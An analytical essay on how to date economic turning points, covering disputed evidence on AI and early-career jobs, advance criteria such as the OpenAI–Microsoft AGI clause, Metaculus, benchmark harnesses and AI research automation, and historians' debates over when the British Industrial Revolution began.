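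Another of their results shows how a data set's end date can produce what looks like an effect of AI. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the job records ended in December 2024, so the researchers had less time to observe these classes than earlier ones. When they counted only jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 graduates followed the usual pattern, with those in exposed jobs finding work faster than their classmates.

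Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were deteriorating before ChatGPT, but stress how much the gap has grown since. Frank and colleagues reply in their October revision that a gradually widening gap is more consistent with an early start than with a sudden change in November 2022.

### Remote work and pandemic hiring

Beginners learn partly by watching and asking colleagues, which is harder from home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company. Engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback on their code than those whose teams were spread across buildings, and most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed. If remote firms find beginners harder to train, they have a reason to hire experienced people instead.

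In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings to study the fall in junior hiring. Many jobs that suit remote work are also exposed to AI, so they estimated the effects of remote work and AI together. Most of the link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring disappeared when they did this.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on their payroll data and got the opposite result. They measured the share of new hires who were young, relative to 2019. When they considered AI alone, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a share 1.06 percentage points lower by 2025. When they also accounted for remote work, AI's effect grew to 1.52 points and the effect of remote work turned slightly positive.

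The payroll version does not clearly isolate the effect of AI either. In the joint estimate, the share of young hires in exposed occupations was already 0.59 points lower in 2018 and 0.64 points lower in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. Analysts should therefore give most weight to the larger gap in 2025 and little to the earlier ones.

A simpler check is to look at jobs that people cannot do from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are all fairly exposed to AI but are classified as in-person jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' relative employment also fell in exposed jobs of this kind, so remote work cannot account for the whole pattern.

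The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be connected. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) compares how much firms increased remote hiring between 2019 and 2022 with how much they later hired for generative AI skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that firms that had taken up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. If moving work online made it easier to hand over to AI, controlling for remote work would remove some of AI's effect, much as controlling for education might.

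Pandemic overhiring is a plausible cause of the fall in software jobs. Postings for developers peaked in early 2022, then fell sharply. A tax change that year also made developers more expensive, because American firms had to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, the gap for young workers hardly changed, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. Overhiring in technology may have worsened the fall in young developers' jobs, but it does not explain the losses in customer service or office work.

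### Tests that try to separate the causes

Data from other countries can help if the same events happened there in a different order or at different intervals. Sweden's central bank began raising rates seven months before ChatGPT's release. If Swedish vacancies in exposed occupations fell behind others during those seven months, ChatGPT could not have been the reason. A further fall after the release would be harder to interpret, because interest rates can take a year or more to affect hiring. The interval in the United States was similar, at eight months, so Sweden is useful mainly as a second case.

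*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, uses government records of hiring by age and industry. These records cover far more employers than ADP's but do not include occupations, so the paper compares more exposed industries with less exposed ones. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise it, Tucker also found that young workers fell behind in exposed industries through reduced hiring, and that interest rates played only a limited role. Here too, some of the divergence came before ChatGPT. The similar findings make it unlikely that the gap is specific to ADP's customers. However, industry is an imprecise measure of exposure, because an industry such as banking employs both programmers and security guards.

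*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, uses the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households in successive months, to measure how often young people started jobs in occupations exposed to AI. This rate began to diverge from the rate in other occupations only in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, it was about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory found no comparable fall for older workers and no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

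A more direct approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) counted firms as adopters if they advertised generative AI roles, and found that junior employment at adopters began to fall behind junior employment at other firms in 2023. But Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment across the whole sample had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022.

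In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government records on workers. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), they also saw early-career employment fall, but their difference-in-differences comparison suggests that AI adoption was not the main cause. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been growing faster anyway. A fast-growing firm that hires fewer beginners than it otherwise would because of AI could still hire more of them than a struggling rival that has never used it.

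ADP removes the names of its client firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison with their data. They compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that used Anthropic's Claude most relative to workforce size. The decline was smallest in the states that used it least. This pattern fits an effect of AI, but states that use Claude heavily may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

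### Which findings conflict

| Study | Data | Marker | Date found | Rival cause considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | LinkedIn profiles | Graduates' share of exposed jobs | Mid-2021 for the class of 2021 | General weakness in graduate hiring |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | US job postings | Postings in exposed occupations | March–April 2022 | Interest rates |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment insurance claims | Unemployment risk | Early 2022 | Interest rates |
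| Lambert and Schindler | Online profiles and postings | Junior share of new hires | Compared with 2019, no single date | Remote work |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | Employment at ages 22–25 | Start of 2023, with an earlier pre-trend | Interest rates, remote work, education |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Profiles and postings | Junior employment at AI adopters | 2023 | Slowdown from mid-2022 |
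| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls, within firms | Employment at ages 22–25 | 2024 | Anything affecting a whole firm |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Household survey | Young people entering exposed jobs | 2024 | None fully separated |
| Tucker | Government hiring records | Early-career hiring by industry | No single date | Interest rates |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and registers | Early-career employment | No main effect of AI | Causes other than AI adoption |

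Many of these dates differ because analysts use different markers. Hiring changes before employment, even when both have the same cause. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and each month 40 leave and 40 are hired. From April 2022, monthly hires fall by one each month, while 40 workers still leave. Hires are down by 10% in July 2022, but employment is not down by 10% until May 2023. An analyst using postings data and another using payroll data could date the same slowdown ten months apart without either making a mistake.

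Unemployment claims and payrolls also measure different things. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations stopped rising in 2023, while the employment gap in the payroll data kept growing. Both can be true, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the gap to firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Reduced hiring lowers employment, but graduates who were never hired usually don't appear in unemployment claims.

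The results on remote work conflict. Lambert and Schindler estimated nearly the same equation as the Stanford team but reached a different conclusion about which cause the data support. The Stanford team identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job title. That could explain some of the disagreement, but neither result should settle the question until someone runs both measures on the same data set. The payroll and household survey figures for 2022 to 2024 also conflict, since the 13-point gap between them is far larger than the survey's margin of error.

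The evidence on seniority is harder to reconcile. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings fell together, and economists at the New York Fed later found the same in an analysis cited by Frank and colleagues. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior postings should have fallen faster. The ageing effect could turn a general hiring freeze into a fall in young workers' employment, but it does not easily explain why that fall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such fall where people mostly use AI to assist their work. Firms may also advertise junior jobs they no longer expect to fill, in which case postings would understate the fall in junior hiring.

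Spring 2022 is therefore a well-supported date for the downturn in hiring for AI-exposed occupations, but a poor one for the start of AI's effect. The best candidate for the latter is 2024, when the within-firm payroll estimates and the household survey both begin to show young workers losing ground. It is also more plausible than late 2022 because few firms used AI before 2024. The date is still tentative, because one of these results shrank by more than half after changes to the data and the other only just reached statistical significance.

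## Dating by criteria set in advance

Economists still disagree about AI's effect on entry-level jobs partly because nobody settled in 2022 what would count as an effect. Analysts can avoid this problem by writing down a criterion in advance and recording the date when the technology meets it. This prevents them from picking a threshold after seeing which one gives the date they prefer. But they have to guess years ahead what will matter, and a technology can meet the criterion without bringing the change they had in mind.

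### The AGI clause

The criterion with the most money at stake was part of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company, so Microsoft's rights would stop short of AGI. OpenAI had defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform, or how to test them on most of the work in an economy.

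VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's non-profit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The board had an interest in the decision, however. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 press report that the companies had also set a financial threshold in an undisclosed agreement the year before. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants could check this more easily than the charter's definition, but it measures profitability rather than how capable a system is. A narrow product could meet the threshold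 if it sold well enough. A system that outperformed every human could still miss it if rivals sold something similar for less.

| Date | What the companies announced |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license some "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft |
| 28 October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI |
| 27 February 2026 | The contractual definition of AGI and the process are unchanged |
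| 27 April 2026 | Payments and licences run to fixed dates |

The October 2025 agreement made AGI harder to declare and made less depend on it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032, even after AGI. But several terms still depended on AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Until the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

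Four months later, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process had not changed. In April they dropped the link. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause, which never produced a date in almost seven years, and it is hard to see what a declaration of AGI could still change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" in August 2025. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat sets this remark beside the new contract.

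### Metaculus's weakly general AI

Forecasters need criteria that strangers can check. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has asked since 2020 when a developer will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. The question requires a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, at the standard of a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize
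- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

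The system also has to be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game. This rules out four separate programs sold under one name.

These conditions are much clearer than OpenAI's charter, but they have become harder to apply. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the required level. But training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so the model might fail a condition meant to prevent memorising. The Loebner contest no longer runs, and few companies have a commercial reason to test their best model on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

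The question was still open in the summer of 2026. A system may be able to pass the remaining tests before anyone runs them, in which case the recorded date will be too late.

### Christiano's doubling rule

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a criterion based on world economic output rather than on tests of AI. People were arguing about whether AI would transform the economy in a slow or a fast "takeoff", and he wanted to define the difference. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

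World output has to grow by 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19%, a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes ln(2)/ln(1.03), or about 23 years. Even in the boom after the Second World War, when world output grew by about 5% a year, doubling took about 14 years, so a "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest growth ever recorded.

The table applies the rule to two invented paths for world output.

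| Year | Growth on path A (%) | Growth on path B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |

On path A, output grows by 90% over years 1 to 4 and by 142% over years 2 to 5, so takeoff is slow. An economist could record this at the end of year 5, a year before output doubles in twelve months. On path B, output grows by only 58% over years 2 to 5, so takeoff is fast. Nobody could confirm this until the end of year 6, and confirmation would take longer in practice because statisticians publish world output months late and revise it for years.

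Christiano expected the slow version. He argued that before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, somebody will probably have built slightly worse AI that already speeds up growth a great deal.

No change yet qualifies for a date under this rule. The rule is also not useful for a single industry, and it could miss a transformation that barely affects measured output. Toner mentions in a footnote to a 2026 essay that some of the people who have thought hardest about the subject consider such a transformation possible. She prefers indicators such as energy use.

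### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A criterion can look exact and still depend on how someone runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. OpenAI began rolling out its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

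The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember between moves. For the lower score, the foundation used its standard harness, the same one it uses for every company's models. For the higher score, it used a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. If someone had set 95% in 2025 as the criterion for human-level performance on such puzzles, AI would have met it on 3 September 2026 with the second harness but would not yet have met it with the standard one.

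Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models or tracking progress, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. The other score is closer to what a customer can get from Astra with suitable software. A criterion that names only the test and the score therefore lets whoever picks the harness determine the date.

### Automation of AI research

AI research is the industry where companies have gone furthest in setting such criteria for themselves. On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have a system that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

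OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company published several supporting figures. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

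These numbers are large, but they measure how much researchers use agents, which is weaker evidence of what agents can do. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full working day to the total. The success figures are closer to the criterion but less impressive. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't disprove the claim. But the claim depends on how much help an agent can need and still be at "the level of a research intern", which the wording in 2025 didn't specify.

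OpenAI also cautions that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measures suggest. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote.

Anthropic uses a graded scale, developed by Epoch AI, instead of a single target. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

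A logistic curve through the scale's readings of 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in early October 2026. That would be an extremely fast transition, and the extrapolation depends on two readings that Anthropic made of its own records with a method it calls a prototype.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

A criterion based on results, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of research, would be more convincing than one based on who does the work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what this implies about their research output. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled it.

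A simple model, not necessarily one of Kwa's, shows why the gain could be so much smaller than eightfold. Suppose a researcher's output is

code^s × other work^(1−s)

where s is the importance of coding, and only the amount of code changes. Output then rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 if s is a third and 2.8 if s is a half. The result also depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Kwa makes that assumption openly, and notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

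In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, the company also reported finding no sustained doubling of pace due to AI.

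The two answers may be compatible. If a laboratory's researchers each get twice as much done, they still have to wait for its computers to run the experiments, so the laboratory's progress may speed up by less than that. Judging whether progress is "twice as fast as without AI" also requires imagining the same laboratory without AI, which even the people best placed to do so are not very good at. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, because METR's own research had found that people are badly calibrated when answering such questions.

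The criteria for AI research disagree about whether anything has happened, and not only about when.

| Criterion | Measured by | Date met |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run for more hours than researchers work | OpenAI | Summer 2026 |
| Coding agents double a researcher's output | Kwa | By the second quarter of 2026 |
| AI at least collaborates on 90% of the work | Anthropic | By August 2026 |
| AI leads a quarter of the work | Anthropic | By August 2026 |
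| Automated research intern | OpenAI | By 6 September 2026 |
| AI doubles the pace of research | Anthropic | Not by September 2026 |
| AI does some of the work with no human involved | Anthropic | Not by August 2026 |

Almost every figure comes from a company assessing itself. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that companies would find harder to skew in their own favour, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers.

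### The case against AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that no criterion for AGI can do what people want it to do. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly went off and changed the world at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither clear nor immediate in its effects.

They describe problems with three ways of defining AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by its effects, as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, but whether AI does so depends on what society lets it do. An AI that isn't allowed to run large medical trials on people can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. AGI can also be defined by what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands the world, but nobody knows how to observe that. Metaculus defines it by performance on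 tests, but developers can build systems that pass the tests without being very useful.

People want to know what effects AI will have, but they can test only how it behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that behaviour is so loosely linked to effects that people could recognise AGI, like transformative AI, only in retrospect. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences. This was a slight overstatement when they wrote it in 2025, because a declaration by OpenAI could still have taken away some of Microsoft's rights. That exception ended in April 2026.

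Helen Toner, a former member of the OpenAI board that was supposed to decide when AGI had arrived, now thinks people should drop the term. She compares it to a fuzzy cloud that was useful to point at from far away. Today's systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. AI's abilities are also very uneven, so systems may meet the various definitions many years apart. Serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

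Toner leaves open that thresholds exist, and recommends that anyone who expects one to change everything name it and explain why. Her examples include AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, AI as adaptable as a person, and fully automated AI research.

### Whether automated research is a threshold

The last of these is the strongest candidate for a real threshold because AI research produces better AI, which can then do more research, whereas electric motors never designed better motors. Slow adoption across the economy is also less of an obstacle, since the companies that build the models are the first to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this feedback loop will accelerate out of control, because research also needs data, computing power and good ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong and that the world should have early warning. They add that AGI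 would be a poor warning sign, since it could arrive long before or long after the loop takes hold.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what such a warning would have to measure. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation. By one simple measure, it has grown 700-fold since 2019. Efficiency affects later discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or, more often, harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress speeds up by itself, without more people or computers, if

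a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when efficiency rises by 1%, excluding any help from better AI. The same 1% rise makes AI b% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by c%.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total, a + bc, is 0.7, so each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by 19% (a factor of 2^(0.7−1)). Growth keeps slowing despite the feedback loop. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that c is 1.6, the total rises to 1.1, and each doubling makes growth 7% faster. When the total passes 1, growth stops slowing and starts to speed up, at first so gradually that there may be no visible change that day.

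Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from the available data that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. By this criterion, AI had not yet reached the threshold in September 2026.

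Even 9% may be too high. At that rate, productivity doubles with every eight-point gain, and at their recent pace the best models gained eight points in little more than half a year. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling. The estimate also starts from reported gains to engineers, and research as a whole has probably gained less. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

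Their condition also differs from full automation, the threshold Toner names. Full automation might not be enough to meet it, because discoveries could become harder faster than AI improves at making them, or the laboratory could run short of computing power. Full automation might not be necessary either. METR objects that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration while people still do part of the work. An analyst who waits for full automation could therefore record the date too late.

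A looser criterion has already produced an earlier date. Altman said in the summer of 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which uses "singularity" for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. If any acceleration counts, he is probably right, but crossing such a low threshold implies little about what follows.

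Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had passed the stricter threshold. CSET warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to the model a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, because a company has to train, test and deploy each new AI system before its researchers can use it. If that takes nine months, a laboratory that passed the threshold in March would see little effect on its research before December.

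## How historians choose a date

Historians choose a date after they know what followed, so unlike analysts who set a criterion in advance, they don't have to guess which changes will matter. Even so, they have argued for about a century over when the British Industrial Revolution began, with proposals ranging from the middle of the sixteenth century to the 1780s. They agree on most of the facts but define the Industrial Revolution differently.

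### Four dates for the Industrial Revolution

Arnold Toynbee popularized the term "industrial revolution" in English through lectures he gave at Oxford in 1881 and 1882, and he dated its start to 1760. In *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* (1884), he described the country before that year as still under "the old industrial system", with the great inventions and the changes in farming yet to come. He had few statistics to work with, since Britain held no census until 1801. He also overstated how little had changed before 1760, because Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had pumped water out of mines since 1712. But 1760 falls shortly before two famous patents of 1769, James Watt's for an improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright's for a spinning machine.

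Historians accepted Toynbee's date for about half a century, according to Deane's *The First Industrial Revolution* (1965). Then, in 1934, the American historian John Nef argued that no such boundary existed. He traced large-scale industry and technical change back to the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, and described the rise of industry as one long process that lasted until the late nineteenth.

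Economic historians who preferred statistics moved the date the other way. T. S. Ashton pointed out in 1955 that almost every available series of industrial output turned sharply upwards after 1782. The last eighteen years of the century accounted for more than half of the century's growth in coal shipments and copper mining, four-fifths of the growth in printed cloth and nine-tenths of the growth in cotton exports. Some of these shares are less striking than they look. Even an industry that grew by a steady 2% a year all century would have had about 35% of its growth in those eighteen years, because it was larger by then. The cotton figure is far too high to explain this way.

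In 1960 W. W. Rostow placed Britain's "take-off into sustained growth" between 1783 and 1802, when he thought the forces of modernisation became irreversible. By 1978 he had extended the take-off to 1830 and described the original two decades as only an "initial surge".

The choice of 1782 or 1783 depends partly on which records survived. Deane notes that historians relied heavily on foreign trade because it has the best statistics for the whole century. Trade had slumped in 1781 during the American War of Independence, so part of the rise that followed was a recovery. Ashton's own short history of the Industrial Revolution, published in 1948, covers 1760 to 1830, so he evidently did not think the beginning had to be marked by an upturn in the figures.

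### Slower growth and the case against a sudden start

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated how fast the British economy had grown and got much lower figures. Earlier estimates for the early nineteenth century put growth at around 3% a year for national output and around 4% for industrial output. Crafts estimated that total factor productivity across the whole economy grew by only 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1801, 0.7% from 1801 to 1831 and 1.0% from 1831 to 1860. Cotton alone may have accounted for half of the gains in manufacturing.

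Estimates like these depend on how much weight each industry gets. Suppose cotton output rises tenfold while the output of every other industry rises by half. Total industrial output then grows by about 93% if cotton made up 5% of it at the start, but by only about 59% if cotton made up 1%. Nobody in 1760 was collecting the figures needed to determine the weights, and Crafts acknowledged the difficulty.

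Lower growth also implies an earlier start, because historians know more about the size of the economy at the end of the period than at the beginning. If output per person stood at 100 in 1830 and had grown by 1% a year since 1760, it must have been about 50 in 1760, but if it had grown by only 0.5% a year, it must have been about 71. In the second case, Britain was already fairly rich before the famous inventions, so its economy must have grown earlier.

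This left little room for a sudden beginning. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, complained that the new figures turned revolution into evolution, with its origins before the traditional dates and its effects after them. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* says the gradualists won the debate, and quotes a survey in which Crafts calls the period one of "gradual acceleration" rather than dramatic take-off.

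### What a national average hides

Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, replied that Crafts and others had looked for the revolution in the wrong place. They use the wool industry as an example. Its national output rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, less than 1% a year, which suggests gradual change. But Yorkshire's share of that output rose from around 20% to around 60%. Together, these figures imply that Yorkshire's output grew roughly sevenfold, while output in the rest of the country grew by only about a quarter.

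| Wool output | 1700 | 1800 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 20 | 150 | +650% |
| Rest of the country | 80 | 100 | +25% |
| Total | 100 | 250 | +150% |

Yorkshire could not have grown this much just by adding more workshops of the old kind. Its clothiers changed how they organised work, obtained credit and sold cloth, and they made some new products. Elsewhere the industry barely grew. An analyst who had only the bottom row would miss Yorkshire's transformation and see no change that needed a date.

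Growth is also a poor guide to whether an industry changed its methods. Papermakers and soap makers brought in machines and factories while their output grew slowly, but coal mining grew at a respectable pace with manual techniques. Berg and Hudson add that the statistics mostly leave out women and children, who did much of the work in the new industries. Some inventors designed machines for them. The first spinning jennies had a horizontal wheel, which required a posture most comfortable for children of nine to twelve.

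These are good reasons to doubt that slow national growth rules out a revolution, but they are weaker evidence that national growth was faster than estimated. Berg and Hudson think the estimates are probably too low, but the same poor data make it hard to establish by how much. A national average should also include the stagnant regions if the question is whether the country as a whole was becoming richer.

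People at the time noticed a change, at least where it was happening. In 1814 the statistician Patrick Colquhoun marvelled at the progress of manufactures "within the last thirty years", which points to about 1784, close to Ashton's upturn. In 1820 the mill owner Robert Owen wrote of the growth of productive power over "the last half century", which points to about 1770. Neither was trying to fix a starting date, but both put the change well after Nef's date.

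### Productivity growth from 1600

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use a very different method but arrive at a date much closer to Nef's. They estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1860 using ten-year averages of the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, both of which historians can measure fairly well over so long a period.

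Wages alone would mislead. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues halved the population, which left more land for each survivor and made labour scarce, so wages rose even though nobody had become better at producing anything. To remove this effect, the economists start from the equation

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the population, a is the logarithm of productivity, and φ is a constant. The coefficient α measures how strongly a larger population pushes wages down. Comparing wages and population just before the Black Death with those of the 1360s gives an estimate of 0.70 for α.

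Suppose the population then halves. If productivity is unchanged, wages should rise by a factor of 2^0.7, or 62%. If they rise by 80% instead, productivity must have grown by a factor of 1.80/1.62, or about 11%.

By this reasoning, England made no lasting progress for three centuries. Wages and population were both almost the same in the 1630s as in 1300. Then both rose, which under the equation is possible only if productivity was rising too. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

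The economists dated the start of growth by searching for a break between 1550 and 1800. The break most likely came in the decade starting in 1600, but the next two decades are also fairly likely, and the economists say they chose 1600 to keep the exposition simple. They put the probability of a break before 1640 at 59% and before 1680 at 73%.

The pace of growth is less settled than its starting date. A 2021 draft of *When Did Growth Begin?*, quoted by Marginal Revolution that year, put growth after 1600 at 4% a decade. Another draft put it at 3%, but both kept 1600 as the start. The rate for the nineteenth century depends even more on the model. In the simplest version, productivity grows by 19% a decade after 1810. Allowing for steam power, which made production depend less on land, removes most of that growth.

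The method also assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. If employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down, the resulting rise in pay would be mistaken for a rise in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues think such a change would have been too slow to matter much. Other estimates differ more sharply. Gregory Clark, whose wage series Bouscasse and colleagues use, estimated that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, though he found the swings in his own figures hard to explain. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per person rose slowly from as early as 1270.

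### Whether 1600 and 1760 date the same thing

Toynbee could be right about 1760 even if growth began 160 years earlier, because the two dates mark different changes. Toynbee was dating a change in how people made things and did business, in which machines replaced hand tools and competition replaced medieval regulation. Bouscasse and colleagues were dating when productivity began to grow across the whole English economy, including farms. At 2% a decade, someone who worked for thirty years would have seen productivity rise by about 6%, far too little to notice.

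Their study provides little evidence about when the Industrial Revolution began. They allow for a second break in 1810, which they associate with the Industrial Revolution, but they assumed this date instead of searching for it. Their growth rate of 2% a decade before 1800 also matches Crafts's 0.2% a year for 1760 to 1801, so their figures don't require a sudden acceleration in the period Toynbee identified.

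In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr sorts historians into four schools by what they think mattered most: the spread of competitive markets, the rise of the factory and the large firm, the growth of the national economy, or new technology. Historians from different schools could accept the same facts and still date the change differently. Deane similarly thought that Nef and Rostow disagreed about emphasis and method rather than about what had happened.

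### Narrative sentences

Even a historian who has decided what to date can't date it as it happens. In 1962, the philosopher Arthur Danto explained why by imagining an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw three Catholic officials out of a castle window. The Chronicler could record who pushed whom and how far they fell, but could not write "the Thirty Years War began today", because that description depends on when the war ended.

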